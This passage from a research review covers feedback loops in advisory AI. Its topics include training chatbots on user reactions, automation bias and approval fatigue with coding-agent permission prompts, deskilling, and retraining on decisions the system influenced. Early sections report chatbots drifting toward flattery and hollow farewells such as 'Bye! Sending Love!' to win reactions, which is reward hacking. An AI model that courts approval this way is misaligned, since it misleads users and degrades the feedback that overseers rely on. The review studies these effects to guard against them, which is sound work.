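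Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, show how much the balance between user approval and other goals matters. They trained a Meta chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. They built a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness, weighted at 0.7, and safety, weighted at 0.3. In a live test, weighting the predicted reactions at 0.1 raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and weighting them at 0.3 raised it by 28%. Because hearts are rare, even the larger gain amounts to about three more per 10,000 messages.

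Both versions also lost some helpfulness and safety, as measured by the other two reward models, and the one with the higher weight lost more helpfulness. The chatbot's tone became bubblier. Training too hard on the reactions could produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without improving the answer. Before this training, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts across ten earlier models, none of them trained on it. A developer therefore can't tell whether a reward is safe to train on just by checking how well it ranks existing models.

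A second Meta project was more cautious with users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of answers. The team also built models that predicted thumbs-up reactions, but found them too easy to exploit if used directly as a training reward. Users often reacted at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks or goodnight, so these models favoured flattery. Users also tended to skip clarifying questions and react to the final answer, so the models also favoured long answers. The team used the predictions only as an additional score when selecting training examples.

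Even the annotators' judgements stopped being a good guide when the team optimised too hard for them. In version 12, the reward model scored the new answers above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team now aims to keep the rate on users' conversations below 65% and treats a large gap between the two rates as a warning. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a recommender improved on some reward scores without a significant change in live engagement.

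Nie and colleagues measured success by increased engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues show with a model that engagement can rise while users get less out of a product. The results from Nie and colleagues are therefore good evidence that the training increased engagement, but only weak evidence that people were better off.

Some developers use approval to choose between outputs, but not to train the system that writes them. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes video notifications. People click more when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number, so a system trained on clicks might start inventing them. To avoid this, the developers use a reward model only to compare notifications, and don't train the writing system on the winners. The click rate still rose by 14.08% where the system's notifications replaced the old ones. Han and colleagues also picked the best of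 several answers, but then trained on their picks.

Feedback can also help when it explains what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models using real users' follow-up messages in 14,000 logged chatbot conversations. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of the original answer with and without the objection in its input. Words that the objection makes less likely count as mistakes, so the training can keep the "yes" and discourage the rest.

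Qwen3-4B, a small model, had the largest gain. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. Its score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8, but the larger Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. None of these tests involved live users. The conversations were old ones with other companies' models, so the models in training could not influence the feedback, as they could if a developer repeated the method on a live product.

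*SalesLoop* (2026) provides the most direct evidence from an advisory system. It describes a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from feedback on sales performance. In a 160-day test in two Chinese provinces, staff with the new rankings made 4.7% more sales than staff with the old ones in one province and 8.7% more in the other, or 1.6 to 2.7 additional sales each. The first result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), while the second was much clearer (p = 0.002). Pleasing the salesperson isn't enough to raise these figures, because a customer has to buy an expensive product. The system could still favour customers who would have bought anyway, but the comparison with the old rankings guards against counting those sales as an improvement.

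## How people's readiness to accept advice changes with use

While developers retrain a system, its users change too. By the thousandth alert, a doctor has a view of how often the system is right and may have developed a habit of dismissing its warnings. An override at that point may mean something different from one in the first week, even if the advice is just as good as before.

### What drives deference, fatigue and better judgement

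Over months of use, people may check the advice less and less. A reliable system encourages this growth in automation bias. Suppose each check takes one minute. If the adviser errs in one case in five, someone who checks everything finds an error every five minutes on average. If it errs in one case in a hundred, finding an error takes 100 minutes, so checking less as an adviser improves is partly sensible. A heavy workload also encourages people to check less, but for a worse reason, because skipping a check saves time immediately and any harm comes later. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) adds that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias.

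Ancker and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms behind alert fatigue. Under cognitive overload, clinicians receive so many alerts, many of them uninformative, that they can't pick out the useful ones. Under desensitisation, an alert loses its effect because clinicians have seen it before. A hospital can reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, but to counter desensitisation it would need to retire old alerts or change how they look.

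People can also become better calibrated, accepting more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, but they need to see the adviser's errors. A programmer whose tests fail a minute after accepting a suggestion learns something about the tool. A doctor who overrides a drug alert usually learns nothing, because harm is so rare. Wong, Amato and Seger found seven injuries in more than 47,000 overrides. Clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues received roughly 1,000 drug alerts a year. A doctor who overrode that many would see one such injury about every seven years, so nearly all of the overrides, even careless ones, would seem justified.

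### Why the acceptance rate can't distinguish them

In the earlier model of unexamined acceptance, the adviser errs with probability e, people accept a share r of the advice unchecked, and those who check reach the wrong answer with probability h. The acceptance rate is then

r + (1 − r) × [(1 − e)(1 − h) + eh]

Suppose an adviser is wrong in 20% of cases (e = 0.2) and people who check its advice reach the wrong decision in 5% (h = 0.05). If the share of cases in which people accept the advice without checking (r) rises from 0.5 to 0.95, acceptance rises from 88.5% to 98.9%, even though the adviser has not improved. The share of final decisions that are wrong rises from 12.5% to 19.3%.

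Smaller changes are even harder to interpret. The table starts from r = 0.5 and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Acceptance rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 12.5% |
| People check less (r = 0.7) | 93% | 15.5% |
| The adviser errs less (e = 0.1) | 93% | 7.5% |
| People check everything (r = 0) | 77% | 5% |
| People dismiss 13% of the advice unread | 77% | 21.3% |

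A rise in the acceptance rate to 93% could mean that the advice has improved or that users have become careless, and a fall to 77% could mean that users are very careful or that they are tired of the system. A developer who rewards acceptance would treat the careful users as a problem.

### A trial that separates the effects of repeated use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a way to measure such changes. It defines four effects, each comparing outcomes under two different histories of assistance. Suppose a hospital measures how often doctors decide correctly in the fourth month of a trial.

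| Advice in months 1 to 3 | Advice in month 4 | Correct decisions in month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80% |
| No | Yes | 88% |
| Yes | Yes | 84% |
| Yes | No | 76% |

The immediate effect is the advice's effect on someone seeing it for the first time, here 88 − 80 = +8 points. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had the advice throughout and first-time users, here 84 − 88 = −4 points. The sum of the two is the global effect, +4 points, which is the difference between always having the advice and never having it. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the advice and people who never had it. Here it is 76 − 80 = −4 points, so the doctors have become worse at deciding alone.

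An ordinary trial, in which half the doctors always have the advice and half never do, would show only the +4. The hospital would not learn that the benefit was twice as large for new users, or that its doctors now depended on the system.

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi stagger when doctors start and stop receiving the advice. In a five-month trial, the hospital would randomly divide its doctors into ten groups. One group always has the advice and one never does. Four groups start without it and gain it in month 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the other four start with it and lose it in one of those months. In month 4, the doctors who have just gained the advice are the first-time users, and those who have just lost it show how people manage without it after three months of help. Doctors who will lose the advice in month 5 still count as having had it throughout, and those who will gain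 it in month 5 still count as never having had it.

A positive immediate effect with negative habituation could mean that people have started to follow the advice blindly, or that they have started to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the participants to find out which. If researchers know which recommendations were correct, they can also compare how often people accepted the correct and the wrong ones.

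The design needs many participants, because each month's comparisons leave out some of the groups. A common alternative is to decide at random, case by case, whether to show the advice. This uses the data more efficiently but gives biased results if earlier exposure affects later decisions. To show how, Wang and Baiocchi model growing automation bias with a running average of past exposure:

S(now) = ρ × S(before) + (1 − ρ) × Z(before)

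Z is 1 if the person had the advice in the previous case and 0 otherwise, and ρ sets how slowly the effect of past exposure fades. The chance of agreeing with a recommendation then rises in proportion to S. Suppose people agree with 60% of recommendations they can't see, 70% when they first see the advice, and up to 90% after long exposure. If people see the advice in half of the trial's cases, S settles around 0.5 and agreement with displayed advice around 80%, so agreement in the trial never reaches the 90% that full deployment would bring. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the benefit estimated from the trial would be a 12 percentage point increase in correct decisions, while the true long-run benefit is 18 points.

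Growing deference improves decisions in this example because the model assumes that people agree with right and wrong recommendations equally often. They cannot spot errors, so following the adviser more is always better if the adviser is right more than half the time. In the e, r, h example, the same trend does harm because people who check are wrong in 5% of cases and the adviser is wrong in 20%. The effect of rising deference therefore depends on how good people's own judgement is.

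Wang and Baiocchi also model alert fatigue, in which people agree less after each wrong recommendation, and calibrated reliance, in which people with more exposure accept correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. Their fatigue model requires people to discover an error before their next decision, which is unrealistic for most drug alerts.

In simulations of growing automation bias, the staggered design estimated the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with enough participants, about 175 when past exposure had a strong influence and about 3,700 when it had a weak one. The median trial in the same paper's literature review had 89. But case-by-case randomisation can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions, so a large staggered trial may be worthwhile even when it estimates the global effect less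 precisely.

The same review covers 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026, only 51 of which (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the assistance stopped. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions. An AI tool did the searching and screening, and one of the researchers checked the extracted data, so the count may be slightly off.

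### Alert fatigue over time

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians and found that acceptance was about 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. This fits the overload explanation, but it doesn't show that any individual clinician's acceptance declined over time.

The study's direct test for a decline was small, covering 46 clinicians and the only six new reminders that had run long enough to analyse. Acceptance of a flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then fell, but patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months before declining, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

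An earlier study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, did find a decline. Doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Recruiting for a trial is extra work that may not help the patient, so doctors may tire of these requests faster than of treatment advice.

Repeated alerts can make clinicians' fatigue look worse than it is. In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians overrode 99.9% of a patient's repeat drug alerts that year when they had overridden the first one, and 58.4% when they had accepted it. A doctor who had a good reason to override the first alert probably still has that reason when the alert repeats. The log then contains several overrides that reflect one judgement, and a developer who counts them separately will overestimate the evidence against the advice.

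Over longer periods, overrides of drug-allergy alerts have become more common. At two academic medical centres, the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, so the share of alerts doctors accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. Légat and colleagues also cite another study in which the override rate rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, though the first figure comes from only 105 alerts.

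Neither comparison follows the same doctors over time, and the alerts may have changed too. Patients' allergy lists contain outdated entries and minor side effects, and many systems warn about whole classes of related drugs. If those lists grew longer, doctors would have received more irrelevant alerts and overridden more of them, even if they were no more tired.

Removing irrelevant alerts can also lower the override rate without changing how readily people accept advice. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired such alerts. Some pharmacists may have started paying more attention, but the rate would have fallen anyway if they had overridden the retired alerts more often than the rest.

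Ancker and colleagues also raise the possibility that people match their response rate to how often responding is useful. Low acceptance would then be a fairly accurate response to poor alerts. It would still be dangerous if people applied the same low rate to every alert, because they could miss a rare important warning.

### Coding agents and habitual approval

The best data on growing deference come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

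The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, whereas experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. A developer could misread either measure alone, taking the approvals as a sign that experienced users had stopped supervising or the interruptions as a sign that the agent had got worse.

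Some of the change may come from users adjusting their settings. At the time, Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that users may have configured it to suit them as they got to know it. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

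Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If everyone who read the command would have blocked it, the share of commands accepted without being read rose from about 83% to 95%. If some testers read it and misjudged it, the true shares are lower.

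Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones clicking fastest. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Anthropic published the results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is large, and it fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

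Approval fatigue resembles alert fatigue but has the opposite effect on the acceptance rate. When doctors tire of hospital alerts, they ignore them and continue with their own plans, which counts as overriding the system. Users who are tired of a coding agent's permission prompts click through them and let the agent continue with its plan, which counts as acceptance. The acceptance rate would therefore make the hospital system look unpopular and the coding agent look trusted, even if people were equally tired of both.

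The habit also doesn't extend to everything the agent proposes. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the commands are probably safe and routine, and plans are easier to disagree with, which explains some of the gap. But the same users evidently still examine some kinds of proposal, so a developer should estimate r separately for each kind.

Most experiments on automation bias can't show whether it grows with use. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved overall performance, but the pathologists abandoned correct first answers for wrong AI estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. Pathologists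 with more professional experience relied on the AI less, but the study didn't measure experience with the AI. Its results therefore can't show whether the 7% rate would rise or fall after a year of daily use.

The evidence therefore suggests that deference grows with use, but it is limited. The usage data cover hundreds of sessions but don't show whether the actions users let through were correct. The tester study used commands known to be dangerous but covered only single sessions. A convincing study would follow the same professionals for months and occasionally give them advice known to be wrong. Bengio and colleagues also report a lack of long-term evidence on how people's decisions change as they use AI.

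### Trust can rise and fall within an hour

People can become more or less willing to follow advice after they learn how it turned out. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave participants 30 problems in sequence. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One group consisted of doctors making diagnoses.

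When a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when trust was lower. They also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

More trust therefore reduced one kind of error and increased the other, whereas better calibration would have reduced both. The doctors saw the right answer after every case, which is ideal for learning, yet their reliance still depended on how much they trusted the AI at that moment. Trust was not assigned at random, and each condition had only about 20 doctors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

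Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from features of the interactions, without using the ratings. None of their methods reliably identified moments of very high or very low trust. A developer with an ordinary log, which rarely contains the correct answers, would probably do no better.

### Losing the skill to check

Someone who relies on advice for long enough may become worse at the task. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study of clinicians who used AI to help find tumours during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). Three months after the AI was introduced, the clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it was about 6% lower.

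The study was observational, so something else may have changed in those months, such as the mix of patients or the pace of work. Estimating Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect would require randomly assigning similar clinicians either to use the AI or never to use it, then comparing the groups. They describe the evidence for such deskilling as nascent. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but the scores came from self-assessments, and people who think less critically may use AI more.

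A loss of skill would be hard to see in a log of decisions. In the e, r, h example, suppose people still check half of the advice, but their error rate when checking rises from 5% to 15%. The share of final decisions that are wrong rises from 12.5% to 17.5%, while the acceptance rate falls from 88.5% to 85.5%. The developer might take the lower acceptance rate to mean that people have become more careful. If people who lose the skill also lose confidence and defer to the system, the acceptance rate would rise instead.

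Overrides also become less informative as people lose skill. With h = 0.05, someone who checks the advice is 19 times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. With h = 0.15, they are only 5.7 times as likely. A developer who keeps using the original ratio will give each override too much weight.

### Whether asking for feedback changes trust

Collecting feedback may affect how people see a system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 images in which a simulated system had marked human faces. All participants said whether each result was correct. One group also had to fix the errors by drawing or deleting boxes, and the researchers told this group the system would learn from their corrections.

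The group that made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. This happened whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. The paper suggests that people remember errors better when they have had to fix them. If so, asking users to correct advice could give a developer better training data but make users less likely to accept the advice, even when its quality hasn't changed.

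*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, weakened this finding. It separated the effect of correcting errors from the effect of believing that the system was learning. In the new version of the image experiment, with 107 participants, neither had a significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy, although people who corrected errors were more likely to think the system had got worse. The abstract still gives the 2020 result, that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. The new experiment reused some of the earlier data, so it isn't a fully independent check.

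Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the system's answers, and some also changed the list of words it gave as reasons. Again, the type of feedback made no significant difference to trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think corrections did no harm here because choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels less like fixing mistakes. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the type of material and the number of items.

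People's impressions changed over time in all three experiments, even though the system's accuracy stayed at 80%. Participants thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better. The text classifier seemed to improve even to people who gave no feedback, and this effect persisted when the researchers varied the order of the passages. Participants never had to decide whether to act on the system's advice, so these results don't show that acceptance would have changed along with their impressions. If it did, a developer could see acceptance rise or fall over an afternoon even though the system had not changed.

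## Retraining on decisions the system has already influenced

When a doctor accepts the system's diagnosis without checking it, the patient's record shows a diagnosis entered by a doctor. A developer who later trains on that record will usually treat the entry as the doctor's own judgement, although it is a copy of the system's output. The less people check the system's suggestions, the more of the new training data consists of the old model's answers, including its mistakes.

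### The error after each retraining

In the earlier model of unexamined acceptance, people accept a share r of the advice unchecked, and those who check err with probability h. If a new model is trained on the resulting decisions and reproduces the errors in them, then

new error = r × (old error) + (1 − r) × h

Each retraining therefore multiplies the gap between the model's error and h by r. If the initial error is 20% and h = 5%, the gap starts at 15 points. With r = 0.5, three rounds of retraining shrink the gap to 15 × 0.5³, or 1.9 points, so the error falls to 6.9%. With r = 0.95, the error after three rounds is still 17.9%.

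The developer may not notice how slow the recovery is. At r = 0.95, the original adviser agrees with 98.9% of the decisions in the log, so a test on those decisions would make a model that is wrong in one case out of five look almost perfect. Recovery is also slow when a new medical guideline makes some of the advice wrong. At r = 0.95, halving the gap takes 14 rounds, more than a year of monthly updates.

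The formula assumes that the advice doesn't affect people who check it. If wrong advice instead raises their chance of a mistake by a, their overall error is h + a × (old error). With a = 0.5, people who check still accept 55% of wrong advice. The error then moves towards h/(1 − a), or 10%, where people who check err as often as the adviser.

| Retrainings | r = 0.5, no sway | r = 0.95, no sway | r = 0.5, a = 0.5 | r = 0.95, a = 0.5 |
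|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 17.9% | 14.2% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 14.0% | 10.6% | 17.8% |

As long as people check something, r affects only how fast the error reaches 10%. An adviser that starts with an error below 10% gets worse. For example, when r = 0.5, one retraining raises an error of 6% to 7%.

People may also check less as the advice improves. Without sway, the gap after several rounds is the starting gap multiplied by the r of each round. If users check half of the advice in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, the gap never falls below about 29% of its starting size, and the error stalls at 9.3%. Acceptance still climbs towards 100%, so the system appears to keep improving.

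### When the new model adds errors of its own

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a system whose training data grow each round by m examples that people label independently and k that the current model labels. A new model rarely matches its training data exactly, but if each model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, the total drift in bias never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m.

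If unexamined acceptances count as the model's labels, (m + k)/m equals 1/(1 − r), which is 2 at r = 0.5 and 20 at r = 0.95. The recursion gives the same multiplier. A model that adds one percentage point of error at each retraining settles at an error rate of 7% when r = 0.5 and 25% when r = 0.95, which is worse than the original adviser's 20%.

Two of the paper's experiments show how much δ matters. In the first, half of the images showed dogs, and the classifier's predictions closely matched that share. Even when the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share it called dogs drifted by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds, and its accuracy improved. The second experiment used pictures of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. The initial model labelled 90% of them as women, and this share rose to 97% after 16 rounds. Even when people labelled half of the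 new pictures, the share reached 95%.

Taori and Hashimoto trace such drift to models that always give the most likely answer. If two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of indistinguishable pictures are nurses, such a model labels all of them nurses. An advisory system could amplify its own mistakes in the same way. For a type of case that the adviser always gets wrong, the share of wrong decisions in the log is r + (1 − r)h. With h = 5%, this share exceeds half once r passes 47%, and a model that learns the majority answer then repeats the mistake in every such case. At r = 40%, it would correct the mistake in one round. The gradual decline in the table therefore depends on the new model reproducing the proportions in its labels.

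### Clinicians annotating with suggestions

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) measured how many of a system's errors reviewers leave uncorrected. Their 18 participants, medical students and recent graduates, marked the medical terms in hospital notes and matched each one to a concept in a vocabulary of over 400,000. In the second stage, most participants received notes in which the software had already filled in about three-quarters of the annotations, and 15% of its labels were wrong.

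The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels unchanged, but individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%. Ten people accepted the label "persistence" for a patient with a persistent cough, though the vocabulary defines it as mental perseverance. Participants who had done well without the suggested labels were no less likely to accept wrong ones.

If people keep only 17% of wrong labels, copied errors should fall from 15% of labels to about 2.6% after one round. Omissions look more serious. Of the harder terms the software had left blank, participants who were given suggestions marked a median of 58%, compared with 74% for those who weren't. A model trained on the first group's work would learn that many of the missing terms are not medical concepts, and would leave them blank again.

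Only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But those with suggestions also did worse on such terms than they had earlier, by 12% on average, while the three without improved by 4%. Those with suggestions didn't notice the decline, and in the exit survey all of them said the suggestions had made the harder terms easier to mark.

Suggestions did less harm when participants had to select a term before the software offered a list of labels. When the list usually offered for that kind of term lacked a correct label, participants kept searching more than 80% of the time. Levy and colleagues didn't retrain a model on these annotations, so the effect on the model's next version is an inference.

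### Wrong predictions that come true

Some advice changes a patient's outcome in a way that makes the advice look correct in the record. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts an intensive care patient will die. A doctor who trusts the prediction switches the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction enters the training data as correct. In this scenario, a wrong prediction of survival is still recorded as an error, because a patient who would die despite treatment still dies.

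One simulation used 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, and the simulated doctor trusted the prediction, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death. Retraining the model every year worked much better than leaving the original alone when no outcomes were changed, but worse when the doctor trusted every prediction.

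A simplified calculation shows how false alarms multiply. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway, and the model also flags 20% of the 900 who would otherwise survive, or 180 people. If doctors always trust the model, those 180 die because of it, and the record shows 280 deaths. The developer then adjusts the alarm threshold so that the model again flags 20% of recorded survivors. Only 720 remain, so it flags another 144 patients who would otherwise survive. Its true false alarm rate is now (180 + 144)/900, or 36%.

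The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUC, which measures only ranking, doesn't change. In one of Adam and colleagues' tests, AUC stayed level while false alarms kept rising. Keeping the old threshold made the rise worse. False alarms grew considerably more slowly when doctors followed the model less often.

Their later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), adds data on incomes and credit risk and mostly assumes that every false alarm becomes a false label. Larger neural networks deteriorated faster when errors were common, because they could fit the false labels more closely. Updating more often did little extra damage if the developer kept all the old data, but more if the developer discarded old cases as new ones arrived.

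One comparison in that paper suggests that even occasional checking helps. The researchers took a model with a 20% false alarm rate and corrected half of its errors at random. Its performance declined less over the years than that of a model whose threshold they had raised to give a 10% rate, although about the same number of false labels entered the data at first. The stricter threshold removed only borderline errors, whereas random correction also removed some confident ones.

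The two papers tried several remedies:

- Dropping every new case that the model had flagged worked best in both papers. It also throws away the deaths that the model predicted correctly, and the first paper found that it improved AUC on these data even without feedback, so the benefit may not carry over to other data.
- Dropping only the flagged cases about which the model was least confident did worse in the first paper than dropping positive cases at random.
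- Reweighting the training cases to suit a small set of clean labels came second in the later paper, but it slowed learning when there was no feedback problem.
- Adjusting the model's probabilities for a known rate of false labels took little computing and helped, though less on the income data.

Methods for identifying individual false labels did poorly, and on the credit data none beat chance. This is unsurprising, since a false label that agrees with the model looks like a correct label on an easy case. Adam and colleagues call their first study a worst-case analysis, and few doctors would withdraw treatment because of a model's prediction alone. The study is therefore better evidence about which monitoring and updating methods fail than about how much harm to expect.

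### When successful treatment changes the outcome

Correct advice can also make the training data misleading. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results would deteriorate without a warning, and a warning lets doctors prevent half of those cases. The recorded risk is then 30%, which is accurate for patients who get the warning but too low for patients who don't. If the system warns only when the risk is above 40%, a model retrained on these records stops warning about the pattern, and the risk returns to 60%.

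Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this at Mount Sinai in New York with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods and, after each one, retrained a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Between retrainings, they changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the model's warnings and saved the patients.

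In the mildest version, doctors saved 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. After one retraining, specificity, the share of survivors the model doesn't flag, fell from 44% to 27%. Specificity varied widely between periods, so the average over all retrainings is more informative. Average specificity fell from 60% to 48%, and to 41% when doctors saved half of these patients. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) gives the loss of specificity in the published study as 9% to 39%.

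Successful treatment may not explain the whole drop. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as low risk died of neglect. If 10% of patients would die without the model, then at the starting accuracy, warnings save about four or five of every 1,000 patients and neglect kills four. Those four deaths could have a large effect because the researchers set the threshold to catch 90% of recorded deaths, and catching deaths among low-risk patients means flagging many more survivors.

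| | Copied errors | Averted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was | Wrong | Right |
| The record shows | The adviser's mistake as the correct answer | A good outcome after a justified warning |
| The new model learns to | Repeat the mistake | Underestimate the danger |
| More careful users | Reduce the problem | May increase it, by acting on more of the justified warnings |

Vaid and colleagues tried adding a field that showed whether staff had acted on a prediction, and tried dropping the patients for whom they had. Neither remedy fully restored specificity. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) explain the underlying difficulty in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Once a risk score prompts treatment, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome, so a replacement score fitted to those outcomes is miscalibrated.

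The damage can spread to systems that other teams build. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts kidney injury, followed by a new one that predicts death. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When doctors prevented half of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that hospitals track which patients' care a prediction has affected. Without those records, later developers can't tell which outcomes an earlier model may have changed.

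### Evidence from deployed systems

The closest clinical field evidence is much milder. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch since 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Whether clinicians agreed with an alert was associated with what they did next. The researchers judged a 10% rate of effective intervention to be closest to what they observed.

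The Toronto researchers estimated that each retraining of CHARTwatch on its own data would reduce its AUC by less than 2%, although the losses would add up over repeated retraining. Vaid and colleagues' simulation produced a drop of 9.5% after one retraining at half the intervention rate. The Toronto figure deserves more weight for a hospital like St. Michael's because it starts from real responses to real alerts, although the retraining was simulated.

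Adam and colleagues cite an example from outside medicine, Malik's 2020 analysis of Zillow, a US property website that publishes house price estimates. Malik found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices when they were too high. The analysis was retrospective but used data from a real market.

Most of the evidence on repeated retraining comes from simulation. Experiments with real people show that suggestions change decisions, and the Toronto study shows that alerts are linked to what clinicians do. None of these clinical studies retrained a system in live use on its own data and measured the result, so estimates of the damage after several rounds depend largely on what the researchers assumed about trust and treatment.

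### Recommenders that narrow what people choose

Retraining can make users' choices more alike even in film recommendation, where there is no single correct answer. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item.

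The simulated users could judge about 98% of an item's value in advance, but its position in the list still affected their choices. A user picked the tenth item over the first only if it looked more than six times as good. The log therefore recorded a mixture of what users liked and what the system had put at the top.

Good recommendations also lead people with similar tastes to the same items, so Chaney and colleagues compared the overlap in users' choices with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When they trained each recommender once, choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, the excess overlap kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. This happened with all four standard methods they tested. Across the whole community, the effect was strongest when the system recommended popular items. Users who got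 less value from the system tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

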